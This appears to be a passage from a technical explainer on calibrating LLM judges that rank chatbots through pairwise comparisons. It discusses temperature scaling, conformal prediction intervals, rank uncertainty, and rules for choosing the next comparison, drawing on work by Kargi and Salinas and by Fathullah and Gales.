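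Kargi and Salinas point out that the fitted β was very low for these two judges, which compressed the ratings, but compression alone doesn't change their order. A likelier cause of the reordering is that calibrated probabilities give more weight to large grade differences, which for these judges were only weakly related to what people preferred. Hard labels ignore the size of the difference. They also count a comparison as a tie if swapping the answers changes the winner, which happened in 46.8% of Qwen3-32B's French comparisons.

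### How much of the gain comes from the temperature

Comparing calibrated probabilities with hard labels doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the probabilities are less extreme and also distinguish narrow wins from clear ones. Kargi and Salinas don't report results for a range of β, though two of their checks come close to doing so.

One check counted human ties as half-wins when fitting β, which raised the temperature by a factor of about 1.8. The rank correlation fell by about 0.002, while the average error rose by about 7 points. For these judges and chatbots, raising the temperature therefore affected the distances between the chatbots much more than their order.

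In the other check, they gave every winner the same probability, so that the size of a win no longer mattered:

| Probability given to every winner | Mean error |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40.9 |
| 0.65 | 27.0 |
| 0.75 | 17.5 |
| 0.85 | 19.5 |
| 0.95 | 35.4 |

In this test, the error was 45.8 with hard labels and 17.8 with calibrated probabilities. A constant 0.75 did just as well as the calibrated probabilities, so most of the gain seems to come from making the labels less extreme. However, identifying 0.75 as the best value required the final errors, which a developer can't calculate for a new chatbot without human votes. Fitting β requires votes only on other chatbots.

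If every pair of chatbots met equally often, giving every win the same probability couldn't change the ranking, because each chatbot's total would still depend only on its wins and ties. A developer can therefore correct much of the scale without using the judge's confidence.

The correction also needs human votes for only a few chatbots. In a test with three judges, fitting β to votes among five chatbots gave an error of 19.2 points, compared with 17.8 for 44 chatbots and 50.1 for hard labels. The rank correlation was 0.941 with five chatbots and 0.953 with 44, so a poorly estimated β may affect the order slightly.

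### Prediction intervals

Calibration also allows narrower intervals around each rating. Kargi and Salinas used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on cases with known answers. They took 27 chatbots with human ratings and divided each one's error by its standard error, which they estimated by resampling its comparisons. The 26th smallest of these 27 ratios, q, then gave an interval for each of the other 28 chatbots:

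rating ± q × standard error

The intervals were meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. Averaged over five random splits, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide with hard labels, depending on the judge, and 74 to 143 points wide with calibrated probabilities. Widths fell by 39% to 70%. The calibrated intervals contained the human rating 92.1% to 96.4% of the time, so the reduction in width didn't come from missing the rating more often.

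Calibration narrows the intervals around the chatbots' ratings, but it also shrinks the gaps between those ratings, so it may not make two chatbots easier to separate. If every gap and every interval width were divided by the same number, the same intervals would overlap. Each narrower interval still gives a more precise estimate of the human rating.

The temperature transferred to new data better than the intervals did. For five judges, using β from the original data instead of refitting it raised the average error only from 23.0 to 23.9 points on newer comparisons, and from 32.0 to 32.3 on French ones. But when q was reused as well, only 71.2% of the intervals on the newer comparisons and 82.4% on the French ones contained the human rating. Recomputing q on the new data raised these figures to 94.0% and 94.6%.

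### Uncertainty about the order

A temperature can also change how certain the order appears. Fathullah and Gales estimate this certainty with Laplace's approximation, which treats the unknown scores as normally distributed around the fitted ones. The variance is smaller when the log-likelihood curves more sharply at its peak.

For two items compared once, with a fitted score difference of d and no penalty, the curvature is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). The variance of the difference is one divided by this, so the probability that the items belong in the reverse order is approximately

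Φ( −d √(σ(d)(1 − σ(d))) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a probability about the underlying scores, not about who would win another comparison. If the judge's log-odds are 4, then d = 4/T. The last column adds the prior that Fathullah and Gales use, with variance 1 for each score:

| Temperature | Judge's probability | Reverse order, no prior | Reverse order, with prior |
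|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Without a prior, raising the temperature brings the scores closer together, which makes a reversal more likely. It also moves their difference to a steeper part of the logistic curve, where each comparison gives more information about it, and this makes a reversal less likely. A reversal is least likely when the score difference d is 2.4, which here corresponds to T = 1.67.

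This gives strange results for very confident verdicts. A probability of 0.999 implies a 0.41 chance of the reverse order, but a probability of 0.75 implies only 0.32. The normal approximation causes this because it describes the scores poorly when the likelihood is steep on one side and nearly flat on the other. Fathullah and Gales acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate for skewed distributions. The prior removes the problem for a single comparison by preventing the fitted difference from exceeding about 0.67. A higher temperature then always makes the order less certain.

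### Choosing the next comparison

These uncertainties matter most when a developer uses them to decide what the judge compares next. Fathullah and Gales start with the prior, fit the scores, and select the pair most likely to be in the wrong order. They ask the judge about that pair, add its probability to the data, and repeat. The selected pair is the one with the largest value of

variance of (s_i − s_j) / (fitted difference)²

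An earlier rule instead selects the comparison that would most reduce the overall uncertainty in the scores. On SummEval, the average number of comparisons needed to reach 90% of the rank correlation from all 240 was:

| Quality | Flan-T5 3B, earlier rule | Flan-T5 3B, new rule | Qwen2.5-14B, earlier rule | Qwen2.5-14B, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 82.8 | 28.1 | 75.9 | 28.1 |
| Consistency | 39.4 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 25.6 |
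| Fluency | 30.3 | 18.8 | 64.2 | 34.2 |
| Relevance | 61.4 | 22.2 | 67.6 | 26.1 |

The new rule needed 7% to 14% of the full set. For Flan-T5 on coherence, averaging both orders reduced the number of comparisons to 20.4 but raised the number of calls to about 41.

Fathullah and Gales also ranked 1,056 stories. They added comparisons in batches of 100 or 400 and stopped at 1% of the 1.1 million possible. The earlier rule did worse than choosing pairs at random because the pairs in each batch were too similar to one another. The new rule worked much better with large batches.

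They ran these tests on the judges' original probabilities. Their argument that a temperature cannot affect the ranking assumes a fixed set of comparisons, but here the temperature can change the set. Suppose a judge has compared A with B and B with C once each, showing the first-named item first. Without a prior, the chances of the reverse order are:

| Pair | Log-odds | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
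| A over B | 6.0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| A over C | 7.5 (implied) | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The developer can make one more call. At T = 1, the rule selects A and B again, now with B first. If the judge still favours A, with log-odds of 5, the final order is A, B, C.

At T = 2, the rule selects B and C, now with C first. Suppose position bias makes the judge favour C, with log-odds of −2 for B over C. The two scaled probabilities for B are 0.679 and 0.269, which average to 0.474, so the final order is A, C, B. C would also have finished above B at T = 1 if the rule had selected that pair, so the rankings differ only because the temperature changed which comparison the developer requested.

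With the prior that Fathullah and Gales use, the rule would select B and C at both temperatures in this example. But even with a prior, temperature can change the selection, especially when the judge has compared some items more often than others. Suppose a developer tests two new systems only against a baseline with a fixed score of zero. The judge has compared system X with the baseline once, with log-odds of 6, and system Y three times, with log-odds of 1.2 each time. At T = 1, the chance of the reverse order is 0.33 for X and 0.27 for Y, so the rule selects X for the next comparison. At T = 2, the chances are 0.34 and 0.37, so it selects Y.

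It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Fathullah and Gales report no adaptive runs at other temperatures. The risk should be greatest when there are few comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that a ranking's accuracy then depends on both the fitting method and the pairs selected. The method in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) selects prompts as well as pairs, but the paper leaves open how well the final ranking reflects human judgments when the pairwise preferences conflict.

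With least squares on the log-odds, the rule selects the same pair at every temperature. The variances depend only on which pairs the judge has compared, and temperature scaling divides every fitted difference by T, so the value that the rule maximises is multiplied by T² for every pair. This remains true with a normal prior.

A linear model's uncertainties may be less useful than the soft fit's. Fathullah and Gales fitted a linear model to the probabilities, and it ranked summaries as well as the soft fit did. But its uncertainty barely distinguished the articles it had ranked well from those it had ranked badly (AUROC 0.546, compared with 0.641 for the soft fit).

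A developer who prefers the soft fit can select all the comparisons using the original probabilities and apply the temperature afterwards. The choice of temperature then doesn't affect which comparisons are selected, although the soft fit can still reorder items if the probabilities are inconsistent.
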